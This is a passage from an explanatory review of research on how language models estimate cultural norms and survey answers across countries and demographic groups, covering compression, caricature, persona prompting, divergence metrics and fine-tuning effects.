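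Doubling the differences between a model's estimates would correct the compression in Model P, whose only fault is the size of those differences, but it would increase Model R's errors. Model R's squared errors add up to 4.58, compared with 5.00 if it had given all four societies the average of zero. Doubling its estimates brings their spread close to the survey's but raises the total to 6.12. Someone who knows little about individual societies is right to keep estimates close together, so the weak correlations are a more serious failure than the compression.

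### Why kissing is easier than talking

The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Mostly the same behaviours were easy or hard for all four models.

Eriksson and colleagues linked this ordering to vulgarity. Some survey participants had also said whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly consider it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The larger the share who answered "vulgar", the better GPT-5 distinguished societies, even after controlling for how much the societies really differed. The researchers had found this link, and the compression, by exploring GPT-5's answers, so both could have been flukes. They therefore registered both as predictions before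 querying the other three models, and both held in all three. The partial correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54. Neither inconsiderateness nor lack of sense had a comparable positive link with accuracy.

The evidence that vulgarity itself matters is weaker than the number of scenarios, 150, would suggest. Whether people find a behaviour vulgar depends mostly on the behaviour and very little on the situation, so there are effectively only 15 cases. Kissing, flirting and cursing have vulgarity shares of 0.46 to 0.55, and the other twelve behaviours are all at 0.20 or below. The link held when the researchers removed any one behaviour from the GPT-5 data, but they didn't report removing these three at once. Something else about the three could therefore make them easier to estimate.

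Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so the training text contains more about them. That seems plausible, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few authors would record how Peruvians and Poles differ on reading a newspaper in a restaurant. However, the study includes no direct evidence from training text. If the explanation is right, much of the relevant text may have been written by outsiders.

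A model might also estimate a country's norms about kissing well even if its training data contained nothing about kissing there. In the survey, societies that put individual freedom and care above loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. They also tended to be less religious. A model could therefore rank countries fairly well on kissing from a rough estimate of how religious they are, but that estimate would help less with behaviour that mainly bothers other people. This would fit the results on value surveys, where naming a country improved answers about religion more than answers about most other topics.

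The models' estimates of change over time give some support to the idea that the models draw on what people write about. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier for 26 societies in which an older survey had used many of the same scenarios. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated changes correlated with the measured ones at 0.24 and 0.23. Both correlations fell to about zero when the researchers left out the scenarios about listening to music on headphones, so these two models had captured little beyond one very visible change in everyday life. GPT-5.4's estimates showed no correlation even with the headphone scenarios included, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's still correlated at 0.35 without them.

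### Richer societies and the Western default

The models made smaller errors for more developed societies. On average, they rated behaviour as 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than respondents did, so Eriksson and colleagues first removed each society's overall offset. The remaining error correlated at −0.52 to −0.77 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

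Most of this apparent Western bias disappears after adjustment for two features of the ratings. More developed societies tend to have norms closer to the world average, which a model can match without knowing anything about the society. Their mean ratings also vary more between scenarios, and the models exaggerate such variation, so they fit these societies better. After adjustment for both features, development had no clear effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and only a small one for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, development is closely related to how much a society's ratings vary between scenarios (a correlation of 0.71), so no statistical adjustment can fully separate the two.

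There is also no sign that the models were better at capturing what is distinctive about Western societies than about Asian ones. When a Western society's rating for a scenario was one point above the average of all societies, the models' estimates rose by 0.18 to 0.29 points on average, depending on the model. For Asian societies, they rose by 0.26 to 0.44 points. The ranges of uncertainty are wide.

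Older models showed a clearer bias on a similar task. Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer questions about moral values, then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and that the underestimation of non-Western values persisted in local languages. The models also underestimated how much people care about purity. This is compatible with the good results on kissing, even if people who call kissing vulgar are thinking of purity, because a model can rank countries correctly and still give nearly all of them scores that are too low.

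The newer models do have a Western default. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the society's name, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, the closest match was Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings weren't especially close to those of real Americans. Among the 90 societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in how close its survey results were to each model's default. The defaults thus resemble the models' estimates of American norms, which are themselves partly wrong.

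### What local languages added

The participants answered in local languages, while the main prompts were in English. To see whether this mattered, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in a language used in each society's survey. With these prompts, the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the compression fell by 22 to 69 percent.

The greater spread was not always an improvement. With Claude Opus 4.6, the compression ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but the correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. This may be partly because the language of a prompt can affect a model's ratings whatever society the prompt names. If a model gives higher ratings in Turkish than in German, asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German will widen the gap between their ratings without drawing on any further knowledge of either country. The researchers therefore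 asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. Asking about each country in its own language added differences that matched the survey better than English prompting had in only two of the four models.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues calculated how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries each model reproduced, on a scale where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so the differences in the models' answers had almost nothing to do with the surveyed ones. This would happen if the country labels prompted only a general picture of Arab countries, but also if the models lacked text about everyday life in either country.

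### Biased samples, missing knowledge or a poor prompt

The survey used convenience samples, meaning whoever the local researchers could recruit. On average, 70 percent of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. A model could therefore describe a country correctly and still disagree with the survey, but there is good reason to doubt that the sampling explains the results. The same participants also answered questions on belief in God, gender equality and personal freedom, and the differences between societies on these questions correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those in nationally representative surveys. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its estimates correlated at 0.30 with the students' own ratings, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt.

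Students and non-students in the survey gave very similar ratings, but nearly all of them took it online, and older or rural people might have answered differently. If young people online are more alike across countries than older people are, the real differences between countries are larger than the survey shows, and the models underestimate them by even more.

Eriksson and colleagues say that their analyses can't show whether the compression occurs because the models lack the knowledge or because they don't express it. The researchers can rule out a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers, since the models' ratings for a single society varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much from scenario to scenario as the respondents' ratings did. Neither asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was nor using a scale from 0 to 100 removed the compression in any model.

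The gains from local languages suggest that the models already contained some of the relevant knowledge but did not express it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned only briefly. Longer reasoning that draws on a model's existing knowledge of a society's religion, manners and public life might produce better estimates.

The uneven results across behaviours are harder to blame on the prompt. The same wording produced fairly good estimates for kissing and nearly useless ones for talking. A prompt that failed to bring out cultural knowledge would probably have done badly on both. Missing knowledge therefore seems the more likely explanation for at least much of the shortfall on ordinary behaviour.

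## Differences between countries: too small or too large

Eriksson and colleagues found that models understate the differences between societies. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found that prompts giving only a country label can exaggerate them. On a measure they devised, simulated national populations differed from one another roughly two to five times as much as real ones. When the prompt instead gave each respondent a detailed set of personal attributes, the simulated populations were too alike.

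The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so each result could be correct for its own case. They also used different measures, and the same answers can differ too little between countries by one measure and too much by the other.

### Measuring divergence between countries

Eriksson and colleagues compared average ratings. Chae and colleagues compare whole distributions, meaning the share of people who choose each answer. For each question, they average the countries' distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then calculate how far each country is from that average, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

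JSD(p, r) = H((p + r) / 2) − (H(p) + H(r)) / 2

H is entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread: H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if people split evenly. The JSD of two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. Cultural Divergence (CD) is the mean JSD over all countries and questions. Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) compares it with the value for real people:

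CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the real answers

A CDP below 100 percent means flattening between countries, and a CDP above 100 percent means caricature.

Suppose that 60 percent of people say yes to a question in country A and 40 percent in country B. The cross-country average is 50/50, and the midpoint between A and that average is 55/45, so A's divergence is

H(55/45) − (H(60/40) + H(50/50)) / 2 = 0.9928 − (0.9710 + 1) / 2 = 0.0073

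B has A's distribution with yes and no swapped, so the CD is also 0.0073. If a model has learned both distributions correctly but always gives each country's more common answer, it answers yes every time for A and no every time for B, and the CD rises to 0.311. If the model answers yes every time for both countries, the CD is zero.

| Answers | Yes in A | Yes in B | CD | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
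| Real people | 60% | 40% | 0.007 | 100% |
| Each country's majority answer | 100% | 0% | 0.311 | about 4,300% |
| The same answer for both | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Collapse onto one answer can thus greatly exaggerate the difference between two countries or erase it, and a tiny change in one country's responses can determine which. If 51 percent of people in B said yes, a model that always gave the majority answer would answer yes for both countries. At 49 percent, it would always answer yes for one and no for the other. The model could make either error even if its estimates of the real shares were exact, so neither is good evidence that a model lacks information about a country.

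CDP also makes errors look larger than they would on an ordinary scale, because JSD grows roughly with the square of the difference. Chae and colleagues showed this by changing the real WVS answers. When they moved every country 1.5 times as far from the average, CDP rose to 254 percent. When they shrank the distances to 0.6 of the original, it fell to 34 percent. A CDP of 450 percent therefore suggests differences about twice as large as the real ones, not four and a half times as large.

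### Country labels and detailed personas

Chae and colleagues tested four open-weight models by simulating respondents from Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States, with 300 for each combination of model, country and type of persona. The simulated respondents answered six of the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, those on happiness, trust, national pride, respect for authority, abortion and petitions. Those from Argentina, Australia and India also took a 50-item personality test.

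The simplest persona was the country label that Tao and colleagues used. All 300 respondents from a country got the same prompt, so their answers could differ only through random sampling. For the expanded personas, a model turned a one-line description from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, into a short profile with a name, age, appearance and personality. The detailed personas listed about 30 attributes, including religion, income, political leaning and exercise habits.

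The table gives the WVS results. "Error" is the average JSD between a country's simulated answers and its real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Label: error | Label: CDP | Expanded: error | Expanded: CDP | Detailed: error | Detailed: CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.402 | 289% | 0.331 | 99% | 0.339 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.297 | 461% | 0.181 | 68% | 0.133 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.247 | 439% | 0.123 | 61% | 0.085 | 27% |
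| Llama-2-13B | 0.251 | 184% | 0.189 | 44% | 0.224 | 14% |

On the personality test, the CDP was 265 to 501 percent for the label, 48 to 81 percent for expanded personas and 31 to 59 percent for detailed ones. Across both surveys, it was 184 to 501 percent for the label, 44 to 99 percent for expanded personas and 14 to 59 percent for detailed ones. Two more runs with different random seeds gave the same pattern.

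The detailed personas had the lowest error in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, although they flattened the differences between countries most in all eight. This is possible because the real differences between these countries are small compared with the models' errors. The real CD on the WVS questions was only 0.022. A model that gave every country the real cross-country average would therefore have an error of 0.022, far below the best result in the table, 0.085, without distinguishing between countries at all. The error score mostly measures how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread of people's answers.

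The flattening may also come from how the researchers built the detailed personas. They drew the attributes from a fixed list without regard to country, so a simulated Kenyan was no more likely to be religious than a simulated German. This probably made the answers from different countries more alike. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their result shows that arbitrary personal details can outweigh a country label, but not whether realistic details would.

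Two other studies used details from real residents. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Given only a country label, Qwen 2.5-7B produced country averages with 0.22 of the real spread. With real respondents' profiles, built from 20 characteristics such as age, education and politics, the figure rose to 0.28. The realistic detail therefore didn't shrink the differences between countries any further, but it didn't improve the model's ranking of the countries either.

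In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) went further by turning real respondents' answers to the map questions into short written descriptions of their values and putting these in the prompt. They tested the personas on other WVS questions in ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, the personas gave more accurate national averages than a country label did, and the largest gains were for countries such as Ghana that models usually get wrong. The personas supplied much of the information about values that the model had to fill in itself when given only a label. Abels and colleagues didn't apply the CDP test, so it is unknown whether the differences between countries would have passed it.

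A good CDP doesn't guarantee that the differences between countries are right. Gemma's expanded personas scored 99 percent, but its simulated Kenyans were nearly twice as far from the cross-country average as real Kenyans, while its Indians and Australians were less than half as far as real ones. These errors cancelled out in the score. CDP also ignores direction, as Chae and colleagues point out, so a model could swap two countries' positions without changing its score. Wang found such reversals in Qwen, which ranked countries roughly backwards on 11 of 42 questions, mostly ones where a higher number meant less of what was being measured. Labelling the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem, so it probably came from how the model interpreted the scale rather than how it represented the countries.

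### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in measures could account for much of the disagreement. In the yes-or-no example, giving each country's majority answer pushed both the averages and the distributions too far apart. On a longer scale, a model can put the averages too close together and the distributions too far apart. For example, suppose that on an invented question with ten possible answers, people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7 in country A and from 4 to 10 in country B, while a model always answers 5 for A and 6 for B.

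| Measure | Real people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the averages | 3 | 1 |
| CD | 0.133 | 0.311 |
| Share of variation explained by country | 36% | 100% |

By the kind of measure that Eriksson and colleagues used, the model shrinks the difference to a third of its real size. The CDP, as Chae and colleagues measure it, is 233 percent because the model's answers for A and B don't overlap. The last row, which divides the variation between countries by the total variation, reaches 100 percent because everyone in a simulated country gives the same answer, even though the model puts the two countries too close together.

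The country labels in the study by Chae and colleagues may have caused a similar collapse, but this is an inference, because they don't report how varied the answers were within each country. Three hundred identical prompts are likely to produce many identical answers, and the errors for the label, 0.25 to 0.40, are about as large as collapse would cause. For example, a model that always gives an answer chosen by 60 percent of people has an error of 0.24. However, varied answers centred on the wrong option could produce errors just as large.

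Abels and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as someone from a particular country, its average answers stopped short of that country's real position on the map, and its individual answers varied far less than people's. The ten-point example requires this combination of averages that are too close together and answers that vary too little.

The disagreement could instead come from the models, the questions or the use of role-play. Eriksson and colleagues asked leading models to estimate average ratings of everyday behaviour, whereas Chae and colleagues had smaller models role-play individuals answering well-known value questions. But Wang also used role-play, a small model and questions about attitudes and values, and still found country averages much too close together, so none of those three features is enough to make models exaggerate differences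 between countries. Wang's study covered mostly European countries, though, and models might exaggerate the difference between Germany and Kenya more than the one between Germany and Austria.

Larger models can exaggerate differences between countries too. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured the share of variation explained by group, as in the last row of the table, on 16 WVS questions from 63 countries. The share was significantly too large in 31 of 32 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 32 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the excess may be a statistical artefact, because small groups differ more by chance. The models answered for only about 90 sampled respondents per question, while the figures for real people came from the full survey.

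Chen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that collapse doesn't fully explain the exaggeration. In a second version of the test, they asked for a probability for each answer option, which lets a model represent disagreement within a population. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall distribution became much closer to the real one (its JSD fell from 0.274 to 0.037), but the share of variation explained by group remained significantly too large in 26 of 28 comparisons. Some of the exaggeration may therefore come from what the model has learned about groups, not just from how it picks an answer.

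To settle the matter, researchers would need to calculate both measures on the same answers, which none of these studies did. If the explanation is right, the models in Chae and colleagues' study should make countries look too similar when asked for national averages, and should produce a lower CDP when asked for the share of people who would choose each option.

### Training on real answers

Developers could also try to correct a model by training it on real survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this with six small open models and found that accuracy went up while variety nearly disappeared. They trained each model on WVS answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then tested it on 80 other people from each country. The persona prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status.

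Alignment, their accuracy score, compares the model's answer for a persona with the real person's answer. Diversity compares the model's answers for personas from different countries. Both use the same similarity between two answers, which runs from 0 to 1:

similarity = 1 − |difference between the answers| / (number of options − 1)

This formula gives partial credit for close answers on ordered scales. On other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and the person's, and diversity is the average of 1 − similarity between personas. Zhang and colleagues report both scores out of 100.

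| | Real people | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Different answers used per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 |
| Share choosing the most common human answer | 50% | 39 to 42% | 46 to 58% |

Training raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points. In Gemma-2-9B, alignment rose by about two points while diversity fell from 17.5 to as low as 0.5. Excluding Americans and Australians from the training data did not prevent diversity from collapsing in any of the models. The trained models didn't always choose the majority answer. For example, 54 percent of real respondents said they somewhat trusted people of another nationality, but nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time.

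The yes-or-no example shows why a model might sacrifice variety for accuracy. If 60 percent of people in a country say yes and the persona doesn't reveal which ones, a model that always says yes will be right 60 percent of the time. A model that says yes for a random 60 percent of personas reproduces the national distribution but is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So a score that compares individual answers rewards collapse, whereas the error score in Chae and colleagues' study penalises it. Neither score rewards a model much for getting the differences between countries right.

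Zhang and colleagues' diversity score combines differences between countries with disagreement among individuals. If opinion in two countries splits 50/50, a random person from one will disagree with a random person from the other half the time, even though the split is identical. With splits of 60/40 and 40/60, they will disagree 52 percent of the time. Most of the human score of 37.9 may therefore reflect disagreement among individuals. A score near zero is easier to interpret, because a model that gives almost everyone the same answer can't preserve differences between countries.

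The test may overstate how much the models lost. Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most probable answer, so a model that put 51 percent of its probability on one option for every persona would look completely uniform. They also examined which of the models' internal units were most active on the survey questions. In most settings, the trained models shared less than 10 percent of these units with the untrained ones. They suggest that training concentrates cultural information in a narrower part of the network, but say this analysis doesn't establish a cause.

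## Differences between people: profiles that return group averages

A model that got every country's average right could still give everyone in a country the same answers. Developers who want a model to suit a particular user often put a short profile in the prompt, listing details such as the person's age, education and occupation. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested such profiles and concluded that they mostly bring a model's answers closer to the person's group rather than to the person. In 80.8 percent of cases, GPT-5.1's answers with a profile were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The figure for real people is about 50 percent.

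Even a model that made the best possible use of the profile would score far above 50 percent, so this number alone is not enough to show severe flattening within groups.

### A thousand respondents and seven models

Zhong and colleagues took 1,000 respondents from the 2017–2022 WVS round and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions under three conditions. In the first, they received no information about the respondent. In the second, they received a profile with the respondent's age, education, occupation, social class, immigration status and continent. In the third, they received a conversation of up to five turns in which a user, played by GPT-5, asked a chatbot for career or investment advice and mentioned some of the same facts.

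The profile gives the person's continent but not their country, so it can't distinguish a Serb from a Swede. It therefore contains less cultural information than the country labels in earlier studies, though it includes more about the individual.

The accuracy score, called agreement here, is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's 55 answers, averaged over all 1,000 people. The second score is the homogenisation rate:

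homogenisation rate = share of people for whom d(model's answers, group centre) < d(person's answers, group centre)

The group centre is the median answer to each question among real respondents who share an attribute, such as an age group, and d is the straight-line distance over all 55 questions. The rates below are averages over six attributes. For the human baseline, Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's answers with those of another randomly chosen member of the group, who will be the more typical of the two about half the time.

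| Model | Agreement, no profile | Agreement, profile | Agreement, dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
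| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

(The dialogue columns average the career and investment conversations.)

Profiles raised agreement in five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27. The two large gains were in Llama-3.1-70B and QwQ-32B, which had done much worse than the others without a profile. With a profile, these five models scored between 0.605 and 0.617. That is barely above the 0.599 that Qwen2.5-7B reached without a profile, when it gave the same answers for all 1,000 people. Most of the agreement score evidently reflects answers that people share everywhere, and the six attributes add little to a good set of shared answers.

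### What the best possible guess looks like

Zhong and colleagues use "stereotyping" in a sense from social psychology, where it means applying a group's prototype to a person regardless of the evidence about that individual. But the profile contains no evidence about the individual beyond the six attributes. If the only information given is that someone is a 57-year-old clerk in Europe, the average for such people is a sensible guess.

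Suppose that a group's answers to some question have an average of μ and a variance of σ². The expected squared error of a guess g is then

expected error = σ² + (g − μ)²

which is smallest when g equals μ. (If the absolute error matters instead of the squared one, the best guess is the median, which is how Zhong and colleagues define the group centre.) As with yes-or-no questions, reproducing human variety costs accuracy. A model that answered like a random member of the group would match the human baseline of 50 percent but double the expected error, to 2σ², while one that always guessed the centre would have a homogenisation rate close to 100 percent.

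A richer profile wouldn't bring the rate down by much. If a profile let a model predict half of the variance in people's answers, its best guesses would have half the variance of the real answers, so they would still be closer to the centre. If the 55 questions were independent and the answers normally distributed, the guesses would be closer to the centre than the person's own answers for more than 99 percent of people. Even a model that predicted nine tenths of the variance would have a rate of almost 90 percent. The rate would reach zero only if the model predicted every answer exactly, because the two distances would be equal.

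So a model that captured individual differences wouldn't score 50 percent, and a rate of 80.8 percent doesn't by itself show a fault in GPT-5.1. A low rate isn't necessarily good either, because random answers also tend to lie far from the centre. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest rate of the seven models and the lowest agreement with a profile, and Zhong and colleagues describe its behaviour as consistent with noise.

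In one side experiment, Zhong and colleagues added short statements from a person's real survey answers about their values, such as that the user is sceptical of government, to the profile given to GPT-5.1. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. They treat this as a warning about assistants that remember facts about their users, though they call the experiment preliminary and note that values and group membership are related. The rise is hard to interpret because the statements were true of the individual. Without the matching agreement scores, it could mean that the model relied more on the group, or that it made better guesses.

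### Signs of more than sensible guessing

Zhong and colleagues give two replies to the idea that the models were simply predicting as accurately as they could. The first is that Qwen2.5-7B's agreement fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it got a profile, yet its homogenisation rate was still 69.4 percent. They regard this as ruling out that explanation. The result does show that moving toward a group doesn't always improve agreement, but a model may use a profile reasonably and still be wrong about the groups in it.

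Their second reply is a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. If a model gave everyone the same answers, the true labels should do no better than shuffled ones. For five of the models, including GPT-5.1, the rate was significantly higher with the true labels on all six attributes. These models were clearly using the demographic information, but an ideal predictor would use it too, so the test can't separate the two explanations. Zhong and colleagues also report only how unlikely the difference was, not its size, and with 1,000 people a difference of a few percentage points could be statistically significant.

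The two replies are also based on different models. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate and passed the permutation test on only three of the six attributes, while the five models that passed it on all six became more accurate.

A less prominent measure in the same study is better suited to the question. It divides the differences between groups in the model's answers by the differences between the real groups. A model that guesses sensibly should score about 1, because its guesses for a group's members should average out to the group's real position. Five of the seven models scored above 1, though Llama-3.1-70B scored only 1.03. The other four scored between 1.40 and 1.77, so they made the differences between old and young people, or graduates and non-graduates, much larger than they are. Sensible guessing from limited information doesn't explain this excess. Part of it could come from models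 producing the single most likely answer for each group, which can also exaggerate the differences between countries. GPT-5.1, which has the most quoted homogenisation figure, scored 0.95 and is one of the two models that didn't exaggerate group differences.

### Why a conversation changed the answers

When a conversation replaced the profile, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate dropped from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, and all the other models' rates fell too. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of attributes evokes a group prototype, whereas a conversation mixes the same facts with details about the individual that override the prototype.

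But GPT-5.1's agreement with the real person also dropped, from 0.613 to 0.557, which is below the 0.584 it scored with no information. Its answers moved away from the centre of the group without moving closer to the person. The conversations could hardly have brought the answers closer, because GPT-5 wrote those conversations from the demographic profiles. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerk from Serbia asks whether a certificate in Excel or in bookkeeping would raise his pay faster. His age, job and country come from a real respondent, but the interest in Excel is invented. If a model adjusted its answers to such details, they would become more varied and less accurate.

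The profiles and conversations differed in more than format. The conversations include the person's country, while the listed profile gives only the continent, although one sample answer under the profile condition mentions Serbia, so the country may have been included in some runs. The instructions with a profile made the model a chatbot giving a personalised response to the user, whereas those with a conversation told it to adopt the user's perspective, and the user's message began "Assume you are me". Small changes in how a prompt frames the task had a noticeable effect in the earlier tests on country labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of conversation.

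The effect of conversation length is also odd. GPT-5.1's rate was 80 to 85 percent when Zhong and colleagues cut the career conversations to one or three turns, but 23.6 percent with all five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more steadily, and Qwen2.5-72B's hardly fell. About 71 percent of the demographic keywords appear in the user's first turn, which suggests that something other than the demographic facts matters. A gradual build-up of personal detail would explain DeepSeek-V3's results better than GPT-5.1's.

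Zhong and colleagues checked the result on 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. Of the four models they tested, three again moved away from the group centre. Using real conversations removes the worry about invented users, but the check measured only distance from the centre, so it can't show whether the answers got closer to what those users think.

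### Flattening without group stereotypes

Models can also make people too alike without sorting them into groups. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and country to hobbies and political ideology. The personas rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. With Qwen3-4B, every persona gave the same rating on 17 of the scenarios, and political ideology explained no more than 0.5 percent of the variance in ratings in any model. The study had no human ratings for comparison, so it's unclear how much ideology should have mattered. Still, personas at opposite political extremes mostly gave similar ratings, whereas a political caricature would have exaggerated their differences.

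On a personality questionnaire, the same models could greatly exaggerate the differences between personas, which had been assigned levels of traits such as extraversion. In Qwen3-32B's answers, personas assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, where psychologists already consider a difference of 2 huge. A questionnaire about extraversion asks almost directly about something the prompt had stated. The attributes had little effect on the ethical scenarios, where a model would have had to infer what a conservative with a certain job and hobby might think. Xiao and colleagues combined the profiles' attributes at random as a deliberate stress test, so real people's profiles might be easier for a model to use.

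### Subgroups in Singapore

Sometimes the developer wants the group's typical answer. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were prompted to answer as "a typical Singaporean" of a given age, sex, ethnicity or religion, or a combination of two of these. A response counted as correct if it matched the subgroup's most common answer in the WVS. The test covered 214 questions and 98 subgroups, each with at least 30 respondents.

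Across 48 demographic combinations, such as Indian Hindus or Malays aged 55 to 64, GPT-4.1 gave the right answer 57.4 percent of the time, and seven small open models averaged 45.0 percent. The open models were most accurate for young, Christian and Chinese personas. They were right 50.7 percent of the time for Protestants, 45.1 percent for Muslims and 43.4 percent for Buddhists. Buddhists are the largest religious group in the sample, so group size alone doesn't explain which groups the models answered for most accurately. Tan and colleagues blame skewed pretraining text, which is plausible, but they didn't examine that text.

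Some of these gaps are small. Accuracy was 44.8 percent for men and 44.5 percent for women, although Tan and colleagues list men among the favoured groups. The gap is wider when gender is combined with age. Among people aged 25 to 34, accuracy was 48.3 percent for men and 44.1 percent for women. Among ethnic groups, accuracy was lowest for Malays, at 41.1 percent. It was slightly higher for Indians (44.6 percent) than for the Chinese majority (44.1 percent), although the models' wrong answers for Indians were further off.

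Tan and colleagues then trained the open models further on the answers of the other 50 subgroups. Average accuracy on the 48 unseen combinations rose by 17.4 points. The best model, Sailor2-8B, rose from 35.6 to 72.0 percent and overtook GPT-4.1. The researchers see this as evidence that a model can assemble a persona from its parts. The test was easier than that suggests, because it reused the training questions and many subgroups share an answer. On 49 of the 214 questions, the most common answer was the same in every subgroup. A model could have improved a good deal just by learning what most Singaporeans say.

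Fine-tuning made the open models much better at predicting the number a person with a given profile would choose, but barely better at explaining the choice as that person would. When another model compared their written explanations with GPT-4.1's, their share of wins on values rose by only 2.2 points after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also affected how evenly the models served different subgroups. In accuracy, the gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank. It widened when Tan and colleagues used an error score that takes distance into account, so that answering 9 when the right answer is 5 counts as worse than answering 6. They warn that training on balanced data can therefore make inequality worse. But they measured the gap relative to the worst subgroup's error:

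relative gap = (worst error − best error) / worst error

When all errors fall, this ratio can rise even though the subgroups get closer together. This happens in their own scores for combinations of age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Error for the worst subgroup | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Error for the best subgroup | 0.232 | 0.145 |
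| Difference | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Relative gap | 26% | 33% |

The difference in points also shrank for combinations of ethnicity and religion and of age and religion. In these averages, the groups with the lowest accuracy improved by more points than those with the highest, but not by a larger proportion. However, Malays aged 55 to 64 had the second-lowest accuracy of the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, and their accuracy improved the least.

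### Caricature in free text

A number on a scale can show how far a model's answer is from a group's, but not whether the answer sounds like a member of the group. An early attempt to measure this came from Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*. They counted a text as a caricature if it passed two tests: a classifier could distinguish it from what an unspecified "person" would write on the topic, and it exaggerated whatever makes the persona distinctive. To measure exaggeration, they had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic and as "a person" on the topic, and found the words that separated the two sets of texts. They then calculated where the persona's text on the topic fell between them:

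exaggeration = (s(persona on topic) − s(person on topic)) / (s(persona, no topic) − s(person on topic))

The score s measures how far a text leans toward the persona's words and away from the topic's. A score of 0 means the text reads like something anyone might write on the topic, and a score of 1 means it is only about the persona's identity. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to write a forum comment about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote about identity issues.

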